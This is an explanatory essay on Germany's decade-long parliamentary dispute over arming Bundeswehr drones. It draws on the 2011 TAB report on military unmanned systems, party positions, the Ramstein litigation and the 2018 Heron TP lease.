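# Germany's dispute over armed drones and the 2011 parliamentary report on military unmanned systems

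## What the 2011 report told the Bundestag

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, argued for about ten years over whether its military, the Bundeswehr, should fly armed drones, and agreed to them in April 2022. A second dispute, over weapons that find and attack targets on their own, was still open in late 2026. Petermann and Grünwald (2011) discussed both subjects in a 276-page report, *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme* ("State and prospects of the military use of unmanned systems"). It also covers fuel cells, road traffic law and the market for underwater robots.

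Thomas Petermann and Reinhard Grünwald worked for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials). TAB is a scientific body that advises parliament on the consequences of new technology but does not vote or draft laws. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run it since 1990.

Members of the Bundestag had practical reasons to want such advice. The Bundeswehr needs their consent before it takes part in armed operations abroad, under a 1994 Federal Constitutional Court ruling and a 2005 act that sets out the details. Parliament also passes the yearly budget and has long expected the defence ministry to submit any contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee for approval. It therefore has a say both when the ministry wants to buy a large armed drone and when the government wants to send one on an armed mission.

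An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft whose human operator, who may be on another continent, watches its camera feed and decides whether to fire its weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two may look the same from outside, and an aircraft can fly itself for nearly all of a mission while a person still controls the weapons. TAB's umbrella term, "unmanned system", covers both. It means a powered and usually reusable land, sea or air vehicle with no operator on board, together with its control station and data link. Petermann and Grünwald conceded that no technical test cleanly separates such systems from cruise missiles and torpedoes. This mattered legally because one treaty then in force banned a class of cruise missiles but not drones.

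The defence committee requested the study. The committee for education, research and technology assessment, which commissions TAB's work, took up the request, and TAB paid for three expert studies. A research institute in Wachtberg wrote about military concepts. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Rheinmetall Defence Electronics, part of a large German arms manufacturer, wrote jointly about technology. The physicist Jürgen Altmann wrote the third study with colleagues in Dortmund, Hamburg and Gießen, including peace researchers and international lawyers. Industry therefore contributed to the engineering chapters, while most of the report's material on law and arms control comes from Altmann's group. TAB published the report in May 2011.

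### Autonomy, and how soon to expect it

Petermann and Grünwald defined autonomy as a technical system's ability to carry out a sequence of actions without human support, in a way that fits its surroundings. The system has to detect a situation it has not encountered before, assess it, choose actions that serve the mission's goal, and perform them. Systems with higher degrees of autonomy also learn and cooperate with other machines. Petermann and Grünwald used a scale from the US Army to grade the steps in between.

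| Level | Description | What the vehicle can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote control | Follows an operator's steering commands |
| 2 | Remote control with knowledge of the vehicle's own state | Follows an operator's steering commands |
| 3 | Mission planned in advance by people | Follows a simple path |
| 4 | Knowledge of the surroundings along the path | Follows a lead vehicle, with operator help |
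| 5 | Avoiding or overcoming hazards | Navigates easy terrain, with much operator intervention |
| 6 | Detecting and recognising objects | Copes with obstacles in easy terrain, with some help |
| 7 | Combining local sensor data | Copes with complex terrain at limited speed, with some help |
| 8 | Cooperative missions | Pursues group goals at full speed, under supervision |
| 9 | Joint planning and execution | Reaches mission goals with little supervision |
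| 10 | Full autonomy | Reaches mission goals with no supervision |

The Global Hawk, an American reconnaissance aircraft with a wingspan of almost 40 metres, stood at about level 3.

None of the ten entries mentions a weapon. The scale grades navigation, perception and teamwork, so it cannot be used to decide whether a machine is an autonomous weapon in the sense above. An unarmed supply truck could reach level 10, and an aircraft at level 8 might still fire only when a person orders it to. Much of the German debate in later years was about what "autonomous" means, and a scale like this one cannot be used to answer the question that lawyers ask.

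Armed forces wanted more autonomy for four reasons. One operator could direct several vehicles by issuing only general instructions. Vehicles would no longer be delayed by sending data back and forth and waiting for a human decision. They would need far less radio traffic because they would process sensor data on board, and this would also make them harder for an enemy to detect. Removing the delay is troubling, however, because part of it is the time a person takes to think.

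But Petermann and Grünwald also pointed out that autonomy makes a system much more complex, which can make it less robust and less reliable. Beyond a certain point, the cost of developing, buying and running the system also rises steeply. They concluded that it is generally cheaper to build in only as much autonomy as a mission requires than as much as possible.

The report called it extraordinarily hard to estimate how soon the upper levels of autonomy would arrive, and cited two American forecasts. A 2005 Pentagon roadmap set level 6 as a near-term goal for unmanned combat aircraft and forecast level 10 by 2015. In 2002, a committee of the US National Research Council had given dates for four kinds of ground robot: a "searcher" in 2005, a "donkey" in 2009, a "wingman" in 2015 and a "hunter-killer" in 2025. The hunter-killer was supposed to tell friend from foe and recognise non-combatants.

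The 2011 report described full human-like autonomy for ground robots by 2025 as not very realistic. Several of the technologies it depended on were immature, including tactical behaviour, near-human handling of difficult terrain, and learning that could cope with the confusion of combat. The report compared the 2025 date with the goal of the RoboCup initiative, which aims to field a team of humanoid robots able to beat the human world champions at football by 2050. The report's argument was that football is surely easier than holding one's own against a military opponent, yet RoboCup's target date is 25 years later.

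The comparison is rough. A footballing robot has to run on two legs, which a military vehicle does not, so some of the difficulty is physical. A state might also field a machine that picks its own targets long before the machine can do so as well as a soldier. The German army's experience is better evidence for the sceptical view. It had tested land robots every two years since 2006, and the trials had shown that even partly autonomous systems would remain very limited in the medium term. In 2009 the army revised its requirements accordingly and divided them into urgent and long-term ones.

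The 2011 report considered it unlikely that within the next two decades (to about 2031) autonomous systems would make decisions that were both factually sounder and morally more acceptable than a person's.

### The Bundeswehr's plans for armed systems

In 2011 the Bundeswehr's large drone projects were all for reconnaissance. Germany planned to take part in a NATO fleet of eight Global Hawks for ground surveillance. A related aircraft, the Euro Hawk, was to intercept signals. Planners had also wanted a first set of medium-altitude drones, starting in 2010, for surveillance deep inside an area of operations.

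A planning paper that the federal government had described to parliament in 2009 nonetheless listed the use of weapons among options that were "conceivable". Petermann and Grünwald expected unmanned systems in general to play a larger part as weapons carriers. At the joint level, planners considered strikes on high-priority ground targets that might soon move or disappear. The army was considering systems that could find, identify and engage ground targets without exposing soldiers, using means that ranged from smoke and dazzling devices to explosives and guns. One variant would guard a helicopter landing zone and suppress enemy forces while the helicopters were on the ground. The air force had the longest list of possible uses, which included air transport and air combat.

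These were still intentions, and the armed forces' joint staff was still drafting the papers that would describe missions and scenarios. TAB pieced together its account from public documents and conversations with experts. Parliament thus learned that the armed forces wanted armed drones before it could read what they would be used for. This is why the report's summary, in its firmest sentence, calls a more open discussion of growing autonomy and of the planned use of unmanned systems as weapons carriers "unavoidable".

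### Crises, arms races and the gaps in the treaties

The United States had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 and well over 6,000 in 2008. Petermann and Grünwald asked what would happen if many states expanded their fleets similarly.

According to the 2011 report, a new weapon destabilises relations between states if it shortens warning times or gives a clear advantage to whoever attacks first, because each side then feels pressure to strike before the other does. Long-range armed drones could have this effect. They are hard to detect, and some can wait for many hours just outside another country's airspace, which leaves the defender very little time to react once they turn inwards. Some types could carry either conventional weapons or nuclear, chemical or biological ones, and a defender who sees one coming cannot tell which. A nuclear power might even fear losing its ability to strike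 back after a first attack. The attacker risks no crew, which may lower the threshold for using force. Even a crash or malfunction could set off a crisis.

The arms race argument is based on a familiar pattern in which one state's modernisation leads others to catch up or build defences. The report drew on American planning documents to support it. The Pentagon wanted to be able to hit almost any target on the globe within a very short time, partly with drones, and planned to increase its fleet of long-endurance unmanned aircraft, some of them armed, from 300 to 800 by 2020. The US Army expected regional powers to respond with their own drones and anti-drone defences.

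This argument rests on mechanisms and plans. The report described no crisis that drones had actually tipped into war, and it wrote of what "could" happen. It had firmer evidence about weaker states. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot batteries shot down all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles launched at them but apparently failed against slower, low-flying Silkworm cruise missiles. Nobody noticed at least two Iraqi light aircraft until they had passed over American positions. A country that cannot match a modern air force could conclude that cruise missiles and light aircraft may still get past advanced air defences.

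Drones seemed less attractive to terrorists. A study by the American research organisation RAND put the payload of a small drone at the equivalent of 5 kilograms of the explosive C-4 and that of a large one at 500 kilograms. A large truck bomb carries 15,000 kilograms. Drones had the advantage mainly where an attacker needed to get past barriers and guards or reach a particular person.

Petermann and Grünwald found that no existing arms control treaty effectively limited conventionally armed unmanned systems. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons forbid vehicles meant for spreading such agents. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe limits combat aircraft with or without a pilot on board, including armed drones, but its ceilings were high and Russia had suspended its participation in 2007. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched cruise missiles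 with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At least in the United States' reading, it did not cover a drone that returns and lands, and may need no launcher. New START, the 2010 American-Russian agreement on strategic nuclear weapons, contained no rule for drones, though either side could raise a new kind of weapon for discussion.

Export controls also had gaps. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 34 states, members are generally not supposed to export unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms or more over at least 300 kilometres. Israel was not a member, yet its industry supplied more than 230 of the roughly 580 large drones traded internationally between 2000 and 2009, more than any other country's. Neither the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, nor the Hague code of conduct on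 ballistic missiles is legally binding, and the Hague code did not cover drones.

### What the report recommended

Petermann and Grünwald worded most of their proposals in the conditional, writing that something "could" be considered or "should at least" be examined. Some proposals concerned industry and traffic law. They suggested, for instance, that the government reconsider its view that unmanned vehicles had no particular economic importance. On security policy, they proposed a review of arms control that would include examining a ban on drones able to carry nuclear warheads. They wanted export control regimes to cover armed drones and the associated technology, and regional agreements in South Asia and the Middle East to cover drones and cruise missiles. They also proposed that nuclear powers consider confidence-building measures to guard against accidental war.

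The 2011 report found no general legal obstacle to armed drones. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and a remotely piloted aircraft can meet these requirements as other weapons can. But because such systems were increasingly being armed and made more autonomous, the report suggested that Germany consider a national review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. This article obliges states to check, when they study, develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

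The report only suggested a review that Germany was already obliged to carry out, having ratified the protocol. The defence ministry was responsible for it. The protocol lets each state decide how to conduct its review, however, and only a handful of the 167 parties were thought to carry one out. According to the legal commentary that Petermann and Grünwald relied on, a review has to begin long before a weapon is bought and leave a written record. They wanted Germany's review to look ahead to very small armed drones, long-range strikes, and munitions that stay over an area and pick out targets independently. One of the central questions would be whether such munitions could tell civilians from combatants.

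For the international level they named explicit rules as a distant goal. Since nobody expected states to amend the Geneva protocols, the rules might take the form of a manual, like the San Remo Manual on war at sea. The summary lists what such rules should address:

- a duty on parties to a conflict to observe humanitarian law when they use unmanned systems;
- a clear separation between control stations and civilian objects;
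- precautions against technical failure;
- duties for the operator to intervene, the technical means to do so, and a self-destruct mechanism in case intervention fails;
- the examination of a ban on fully autonomous armed systems.

The last item called only for a ban to be examined, "as far and as long as" such systems cannot meet all requirements for targeting, and for the precautions that protect civilians, in the same way as non-autonomous systems do. Even in the more detailed final chapter, the strongest wording is that a ban "could" be negotiated. The ban would not cover a machine that protected civilians as well as a human-operated weapon does, so the objection is to the technology's current limits.

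Other passages are hard to reconcile with that. The final chapter also mentions the option of banning any automated attack function, with no such condition. The legal chapter relays the position of Altmann's group that the law of war does not permit fully autonomous weapons, because nobody could properly answer for what they do. Better sensors would not remove that objection. The report did not reconcile the two lines of argument, and a reader in 2011 could have found in it a case for either a temporary or a permanent ban.

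### The committee's response

The report became an official parliamentary document on 2 September 2011, as Bundestag paper 17/6904. This version, *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2011), opens with a foreword by the research committee, signed by its chair, Ulla Burchardt, and five rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group. They called the report a useful aid for the relevant specialist committees and thought it advisable to examine and define the future role of unmanned systems in the Bundeswehr.

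Their own examples were scouting, finding explosives and moving dangerous goods, all tasks in which unmanned systems keep soldiers out of danger. They acknowledged that the new systems would require some thought about arms control and international law. They did not mention armed drones or growing autonomy in the foreword, although TAB had called open debate on both unavoidable. They also left out the Article 36 review and the possible ban. A foreword that five parties have to sign is likely to be bland, so the omission does not necessarily mean that anyone had rejected the proposals.

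TAB chose a different emphasis for its own readers in *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systemen*, a four-page account of the project published in February 2012. The headline was "Autonom und bewaffnet" (autonomous and armed), and the text named these as the two significant trends. It described progress on telling friend from foe and recognising non-combatants as unclear, at least for the medium term. It also said more bluntly than the long report that ethics and humanitarian law should not merely adjust to whatever the technology makes possible, and that politicians, officers and scientists should at least try to make moral and legal norms hold in this field.

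## The arguments for and against arming the Bundeswehr's drones

In August 2012, the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, described armed drones in much simpler terms than TAB's short account had six months earlier. He told *Die Welt* that a drone was "nothing other than an aircraft without a pilot", and since aircraft may carry weapons, he saw no reason why drones should not. He also called such weapons ethically neutral, like other military equipment. Brzoska and Altmann (2013), in *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme*, replied that if the two were the same, the Bundeswehr could go on using the aircraft it had. In their view, the missing pilot matters because it makes force less dangerous for the side that uses it, which is both a military advantage and a political risk.

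### The case for arming

The defence ministry (BMVg)'s 2020 report, *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte*, gives the fullest version of the supporters' case. Its main example is an attack on the German camp at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, on 31 August 2019. The crew of an unarmed Heron 1 drone watched Taliban fighters set up a rocket position and fire eight rockets towards the camp, four of which landed inside. Nobody was hurt, because the crew could raise the alarm, but they could not strike the launchers. German drone crews described sitting in their container "condemned to watch" while comrades came under attack.

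Supporters also argue that a drone crew can observe for longer before it fires. Schlie (2013), then the ministry's political director, made this point in *Zur Zukunft der Drohnen*. A fighter pilot has only the few seconds of the approach to check a target, while a drone crew may have watched the place for hours. The crew can also steer a guided missile away if a bystander walks into range, which is impossible with a mortar shell. Schlie's article opened a forum in the journal *S+F*, in which Roderich Kiesewetter, a deputy of the centre-right CDU and a retired colonel, put the wait for conventional air support at 20 to 30 minutes. He saw no new ethical problem in distance, since a cruise missile also separates the attacker from the victim.

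The ministry said it chose the Heron TP, the large Israeli-made drone that Germany leases, mainly because the aircraft can carry weapons with an explosive charge small enough to use against an attacker close to German soldiers or to a house. It added that an enemy who merely suspects an armed drone is overhead may decide not to attack.

These arguments rest on a duty of care. The Bundestag sends soldiers abroad, and its petitions committee held that they have a right to the best possible protection. The liberal FDP called armed drones imperative for the missions in Afghanistan and Mali, according to a Bundestag committee report. Many members of the centre-left SPD objected, but some of the party's specialists agreed. Forum DL21 (2020), a group on the party's left that campaigned against arming, acknowledged that Eva Högl, a Social Democrat and parliament's commissioner for the armed forces,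 supported arming the drones. The SPD deputies responsible for defence also supported it, on condition that Germany ruled out extrajudicial killing and fully automated drones.

### The case against

Die Linke, the party furthest to the left, rejected armed drones altogether. Its parliamentary motion *Keine Beschaffung von bewaffneten Drohnen* (Hänsel, Hunko and colleagues, 2018) raised fundamental objections based on international law and ethics. The Greens gave more detailed reasons in *Keine Beschaffung bewaffneter Drohnen für die Bundeswehr* (Keul, Bause and colleagues, 2020), which argued that none of the Bundeswehr's eleven armed missions at the time had a use for the weapon. The Greens said that the United Nations did not intend to use armed drones in its peacekeeping mission in Mali, and that Germany had good reasons to stay out of France's separate counter-terrorism campaign there.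 They argued that if the government wanted to join such campaigns, it should say so before discussing equipment.

Omid Nouripour, the Greens' security spokesman in 2013, also argued that the gap in the Bundeswehr's abilities was much smaller than the minister suggested. American armed drones were already flying in Afghanistan, but the government, answering a parliamentary question, said they had supported German soldiers there only twice. The figure weakens the case for armed drones but does not settle the matter. The ministry later pointed out that allied drones were often busy elsewhere, which would also explain why they rarely supported German soldiers.

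Bernhard Koch, who studied the ethics of armed conflict at an institute for theology and peace in Hamburg, objected to de Maizière's phrase about ethical neutrality. A screwdriver is neutral, Koch wrote, because it can repair a defibrillator or a bomb. Weapons are for violence, he argued, and if violence is wrong unless something justifies it, there is a presumption against every weapon. This argument counters the phrase, but it applies equally to rifles and fighter jets, so it cannot show that a drone is worse than what the Bundeswehr already has. Koch accepted that a drone might be the better choice in some situations. The churches took a large part in the debate between 2009 and 2013. In *Kampfdrohnen!?*, Frey (2021) was still calling on them and the peace movement to protest.

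The SPD, which governed with the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, had at first signalled that it would agree to arm the drones, but its leaders refused in December 2020. Norbert Walter-Borjans, the party's co-leader, said the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin, DW reported. He also said the Bundestag had not debated the question enough. Rolf Mützenich, who led the SPD's deputies, pointed them to Azerbaijan's massive use of drones against Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh, according to the campaign site Neue Entspannungspolitik.

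The complaint about too little debate was weak, because the ministry had streamed a series of public discussions and the defence committee had held a hearing that October. Keul and colleagues, who wanted the same outcome as Walter-Borjans, wrote that both sides had exchanged their arguments sufficiently. The security analyst Claudia Major also rejected the complaint, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Carnegie commentary attributed the refusal to fear of losing voters to Die Linke. That may have been the motive, but it does not answer the remark about the joystick. Mützenich's example concerned how armed drones spread and what they do in a war between states. It is a reason to negotiate limits on them, but it has little bearing on whether a German convoy in Mali should have one overhead.

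### What an armed drone could have changed near Kunduz

The kind of ambush that supporters describe resembles one that took place on Good Friday, 2 April 2010. An infantry company was searching roads for buried bombs near the village of Isa Khel, less than five kilometres from its camp in Kunduz. *Isa Khel und das Karfreitagsgefecht 2010*, by the Bundeswehr's historians at the ZMSBw, describes how a reconnaissance drone crashed and four soldiers went to look for it. At about one in the afternoon, between 40 and 80 insurgents attacked them with rifles and anti-tank weapons and almost surrounded them. The company fought for more than an hour to get them out. One soldier, Robert Hartert, later died of his wounds.

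American jets then made low passes while the Germans on the ground were still fighting. As the unit pulled back, a bomb exploded against an armoured vehicle and severely wounded five soldiers nearby. Two of them, Nils Bruns and Martin Augustyniak, died.

A large drone overhead might have spotted the attackers as they gathered, but an unarmed one could have done that too. The Bundeswehr had started flying the unarmed Heron 1 in Afghanistan only the month before. An armed drone could have made a difference during the hour when the four men were almost surrounded. The jets that arrived do not seem to have solved that problem, since the historians mention low passes but no air strike. A missile with a small warhead is meant for this situation, where friend and enemy are close together.

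Firing a missile would still have been dangerous. A year later, near Sangin in the south of the country, a missile from an American drone appears to have killed two American soldiers during a firefight, apparently because of battlefield confusion, according to *U.S. Soldiers Reportedly Killed In First-Ever Friendly Fire Drone Incident* (2011). A missile also could not have done much about the bomb that killed Bruns and Augustyniak, unless the drone's crew had seen somebody planting it. A shorter fight might have changed the retreat as well, but nobody can know that.

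These arguments assume that a drone is already at the scene. Nouripour objected that the Bundeswehr could never send one with every patrol, so an armed drone would often have to fly to the fight, just as a jet does. The 2019 rocket attack is therefore a stronger example for the ministry than the better-known battle, because the drone was already overhead and its crew had found the launchers before they fired.

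### Is force without risk used more readily?

Brzoska and Altmann took up the 2011 report's worry that drones could lower the threshold for using force. Danger to its own soldiers is one of the things that restrain a democratic government, and drones remove part of that danger. The claim that drones also spare civilians could weaken restraint further. Brzoska and Altmann conceded that manned aircraft can destroy everything a drone can, and that people would still make the decision. They cited the German submarine campaign against convoys in the First World War and the bombing of cities in the Second as cases in which states, tempted by new technology, had attacked new targets. The comparisons are loose, since submarine and bomber crews died in large numbers.

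The American record is more relevant. President Barack Obama greatly expanded the drone strikes that George W. Bush had begun outside recognised war zones. Nouripour argued that drones had made possible operations that would once have been too dangerous for soldiers. Keul and colleagues could later cite Obama's own remark, from late 2020, that armed drones give political leaders the illusion that it is not war. This admission deserves some weight because Obama approved the strikes. But it reflects one country's experience after the attacks of 2001, and nobody can say how many raids or bombing missions the United States would have ordered without drones.

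Germany's situation differs from that of the United States in two ways. Kiesewetter considered the Bundestag's vote on armed missions a better safeguard than the informal American procedure. The ministry also intended its crews to work in the area of operations, near the troops they support, so Germany would still be putting people at risk. But the Bundestag votes on a whole mission, not on each strike. Keul and colleagues expected pressure to expand the drones' use after the vote, when allies asked for them or commanders found uses beyond guarding convoys. The ministry answered that a national reservation could keep German drones inside the area the Bundestag had approved, but this would not limit how often they fired there. The argument that drones lower the threshold for using force is therefore more convincing about the gradual widening of a mission than about the decision to start one.

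### Distance, judgement and civilian deaths

The 2011 report gave arguments for and against placing operators far from the fighting. The argument in favour was that modern sensors are often better than human senses and that a distant operator can decide under less stress. Petermann and Grünwald quoted a 2009 legal manual on air warfare, which described remote operators as possibly more reliable than aircrews "facing enemy defences and other distractions". But experience with crews who flew armed Predator drones from a control room in Nevada suggested physical, mental and psychological stress comparable to that of combat pilots, though the report gave no figures for this. The operator may also know less than someone on the spot, because even live video does not always show clearly who a person is. Petermann and Grünwald leaned towards the view that the sensors gave a good technical basis for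 deciding whether to attack or break off, but warned that better technology would not by itself guarantee lawful attacks.

Nine years later, the defence ministry's summary of research cited studies that found depression, addiction and exhaustion in drone crews, more often among those who worked long hours for years without support. Firing could also cause "moral injury", the distress of having acted against one's conscience. Post-traumatic stress disorder was rather rare and less common than among pilots in the area of operations.

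These findings weaken arguments on both sides. People who suffer in this way do not seem to treat killing as a video game, which counts against the joystick remark. Their suffering also counts against the picture of a calm operator who judges better because nothing is at stake. None of the findings measures how often crews misjudge a target, which matters most here. They also may not apply to German crews, who would not go home after their shifts as the Nevada crews did.

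Under the German procedure, the pilot would not decide alone whether to fire. The crew reports a hostile act to a command post, which sees the same video. An officer there, usually of staff rank or higher, checks the rules and consults a legal adviser before clearing the weapon for use. The commander of the troops on the ground then normally calls for the shot. Officers from other participating countries can veto it, and the more likely civilian harm is, the higher the rank that has to decide. These checks should catch hasty decisions, but they help less when the video is misleading, because everyone in the chain sees the same video.

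Opponents relied mainly on American strikes for evidence of civilian harm.

| Who cited the figure | Strikes covered | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nouripour, 2013 | Pakistan | 400 to 900, including up to 200 children |
| Schörnig, 2013 | Pakistan | At least 16 per cent of victims |
| Keul and colleagues, 2020 | Outside actual war zones | 1,725, including 397 children |

All three figures originate with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, and they are hard to reconcile with claims that the strikes are surgical. In *Militärische Drohnen einschränken*, a resolution that the Berlin SPD adopted, Zimmermann and Budweg (2020) concluded that the deaths breached humanitarian law. The numbers alone do not establish a breach, because whether harm is disproportionate also depends on the expected military advantage.

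The figures also cannot show whether a drone is less precise than a jet, which would require comparing the two on similar missions. The American strikes were mostly intelligence-based attempts to kill selected people far from any friendly troops. Franke (2021) pointed out in *Drohnenkrieg* that the quality of informants on the ground is the same whether or not the aircraft has a pilot, while drones collect better signals intelligence because they stay longer. The deaths in Pakistan are therefore better evidence of how the United States chose its targets than of how a German crew would defend a camp. Niklas Schörnig, a peace researcher in Frankfurt and a critic of the purchase, accepted that armed drones could help soldiers caught in an ambush. He doubted only that they would spare civilians in practice as they do in theory.

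### Targeted killing and the Ramstein ruling

Both sides said they rejected the American practice of targeted killing, but they disagreed about whether a promise not to adopt it was enough. In 2013 Schlie wrote that targeted killings broke German law, whatever the weapon. The ministry's 2020 report used the narrower term "extralegal" killing, which it ruled out under any circumstances. Its principles allow armed drones to attack legitimate military targets in an armed conflict. Otherwise, the drones may generally be used against people only to avert a threat to life or limb.

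Petermann and Grünwald summarised a hearing in the US House of Representatives at which lawyers agreed that, in an armed conflict, a member of an armed group with a continuing combat role is a lawful target. They disagreed about where such a conflict ends. Some would confine strikes to places with sustained fighting and leave suspects elsewhere to the police. Others saw no geographical limit, or justified strikes elsewhere as self-defence. Under the German principles, an officer could apparently order an attack on a particular Taliban commander in a war zone, which most people would call a targeted killing. The principles exclude strikes like those in Yemen, but only as long as the government does not adopt the wider American reading of the law.

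Keul and colleagues thought that acquiring armed drones might lead Germany to accept targeted killings. They wrote that the United States called the practice illegal when Israel began using armed drones for it in 2000, but changed its position once it had armed drones too. They also objected that victims could not claim compensation from the state in German courts, citing a 2016 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. The ministry promised disciplinary proceedings and, where it suspected a crime, referral to prosecutors. But it keeps rules of engagement secret so that enemies cannot adapt to them, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the rules are followed.

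Germany was already involved in the American strikes through Ramstein, a US air base in the south-west of the country. "All the data travelling to and from the drones passes through Ramstein," the lawyer Andreas Schüller told the news agency dpa (*Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks*, 2025). Yemenis whose relatives had died in a 2012 strike on the village of Khashamer sued the German government for failing to act. In March 2019 a higher administrative court partly agreed with them, finding that the government had not investigated enough to claim that it knew of no American violations. An FDP deputy called out "But that's not us!" when Keul (2019) cited this judgment in the Bundestag against arming the Bundeswehr's drones.

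The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' complaint on 15 July 2025. It recognised a general German duty to protect fundamental human rights and core norms of international law, as heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling* reports. This can become a concrete duty towards foreigners abroad, but only with a "sufficient connection" to Germany, according to Associated Press' *Top German court rejects case over U.S. drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). There must also be a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, and the judges saw none. The evidence did not show that the United States had used unacceptable criteria for choosing military targets in Yemen, so they left open whether Germany was responsible.

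Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) welcomed the court's recognition that Germany might owe protection in a case entirely abroad, even when another state creates the danger. It criticised the court for not letting judges fully review the government's reading of international law. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the plaintiffs, said that legal protection for individuals remained theoretical.

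The FDP deputy had a point, because the ruling is about whether Germany must restrain an ally, while a German officer who ordered an unlawful strike would answer directly to German law. The court also did not declare the American strikes lawful. But the case partly supports the Greens' worry about enforcement. After more than ten years of litigation, the court recognized a duty that did not help the plaintiffs. Rules can forbid the Bundeswehr to kill people as the United States did in Yemen, but victims have little prospect of enforcing those rules, so compliance will depend mostly on ministers, deputies and prosecutors.

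### Do armed drones lead to autonomous weapons?

Schörnig called the purchase of armed drones a first step onto a slippery slope towards drones that decide for themselves when to fire. Remote control is too slow for air combat, where an aircraft has to react in fractions of a second, and an enemy can jam the radio link. A drone that makes its own firing decisions solves both problems, and he argued that even a rumour that one state was building such a machine would push others to follow. He thought that doing without armed drones would be the surest way to prevent this, but feared that the chance of an international ban on them had already gone.

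The ministry replied that its drones are under human control at all times and so are not autonomous weapons, which the government rejects. This is true of the Heron TP, but it does not address Schörnig's argument, which was about what armed forces would want next.

Dickow (2015) offers better evidence in *Robotik*, a study for a Berlin foreign policy institute. He expected "creeping" automation, in which software first filters what operators see and then suggests what they might do. A person may still press the button, but only after a machine has narrowed the choice. Dickow also described MANTIS, a gun system that had already reached the next stage. The Bundeswehr bought it in 2009 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Once someone has armed it, it acts on its own, and a person can only watch it and stop it. It was automated for speed, which fits Schörnig's argument, but it is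 a ground-based system for protecting a camp, not a drone.

More recent German plans also point towards autonomy. A 2024 Bundestag paper predicted swarms of drones that identify and attack targets autonomously. Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that the committee approved the purchase of loitering munitions in February 2026. These drones circle while a person or software searches for a target, then destroy themselves in the attack. These plans came after the decision to arm the Heron TP, but not necessarily because of it. The Heron TP is a large, slow aircraft for surveillance and occasional strikes. The pressure towards autonomy that Schörnig described comes from jamming and the need for speed, both of which Germany would have faced without arming the Heron TP.

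## How the Bundestag came to approve armed drones in 2022

Both sides had most of these arguments ready by 2013, and neither case changed much over the next nine years. The governing parties did change, and successive coalitions split the decision into smaller ones. They decided first whether to examine the question, then which aircraft to lease, and then whether to buy missiles for it. They put off deciding whether to send an armed drone on a mission.

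### From the first plans to an unarmed lease

When de Maizière spoke in favour of armed drones in August 2012, the CDU/CSU governed with the FDP. The FDP lost all its seats in the September 2013 election, and the CDU/CSU formed a coalition with the SPD. In their coalition agreement late that year, the parties promised to examine the legal, ethical and security questions before acquiring qualitatively new weapons, especially unmanned aircraft with combat capabilities. The agreement left open whether to buy armed drones, so the parties could govern together despite disagreeing about them.

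The defence committee held a public hearing on the legal and ethical questions in 2014. The defence ministry dates the intense phase of the dispute from that year, but it did not organise its own public debate until 2020. Metis' *Unbemannte Systeme* (2022), a study from the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, criticised the ministry and the armed forces for joining the discussion very late.

Meanwhile, the ministry looked for an aircraft. In January 2016 the Bundeswehr spoke only of "three to five systems". By that summer it wanted five Heron TPs as a stopgap until a European drone was ready, as deputies from Die Linke noted in the questions printed with the federal government's answer, *Zeitplan zur Beschaffung von fünf bewaffnungsfähigen Drohnen der MALE-Klasse* (2016). "Bewaffnungsfähig" means "capable of being armed". The term allowed the ministry to choose an aircraft for its ability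 to carry weapons while telling parliament that the decision on weapons was still open.

The American company General Atomics, which makes the rival Predator and Reaper drones, challenged the choice in court. The ministry defended its choice partly by arguing that the Heron TP was precise enough to use in towns. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf removed the legal obstacle on 31 May 2017, according to the questions in the Bundesregierung's *Geplante Bewaffnung der in Israel stationierten deutschen Kampfdrohnen* (2017). But the SPD declined to approve the contract before the election that September.

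The same parties formed another coalition in March 2018. They agreed that the Bundestag would decide on weapons only after a "detailed assessment" under international law, constitutional law and ethics. Postponing that decision allowed the SPD to accept the aircraft. Mönch's *Airbus signs contract for HERON TP drones capable of carrying weapons* reports that parliament gave its approval on 13 June 2018 and that Airbus then signed the contract as operator.

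The nine-year lease of five aircraft and four ground stations cost €717 million. Germany agreed to pay Israel another €176 million to host the drones at Tel Nof, an air base near Tel Aviv, because they were not yet cleared to fly in German airspace. A first deployment would cost a further €100 million. Parliament committed almost €1 billion to drones that could carry weapons, but a resolution attached to the funding barred the ministry from arming them. This compromise probably made later approval easier, because the remaining request was for a much smaller sum and the crews were already training.

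### The refusal of December 2020

The defence ministry held its promised debate in the spring of 2020, without an audience in the room because of the pandemic. Most participants supported arming drones. During a live chat, a viewer asked the ministry whether parliament would decide before the next election, since armed drones might frighten off voters. The ministry replied that parliament was free to decide as it wished.

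In its report of 3 July 2020, the BMVg also explained what arming would require besides political approval. The ministry would have to buy the missiles, fit them to the aircraft and have them certified. It would also have to carry out an Article 36 review, and train and license the crews. The Bundestag would have to lift its earlier resolution. The ministry expected to need at least one year to get the first armed drone ready for a mission, and at least two to get the system fully ready.

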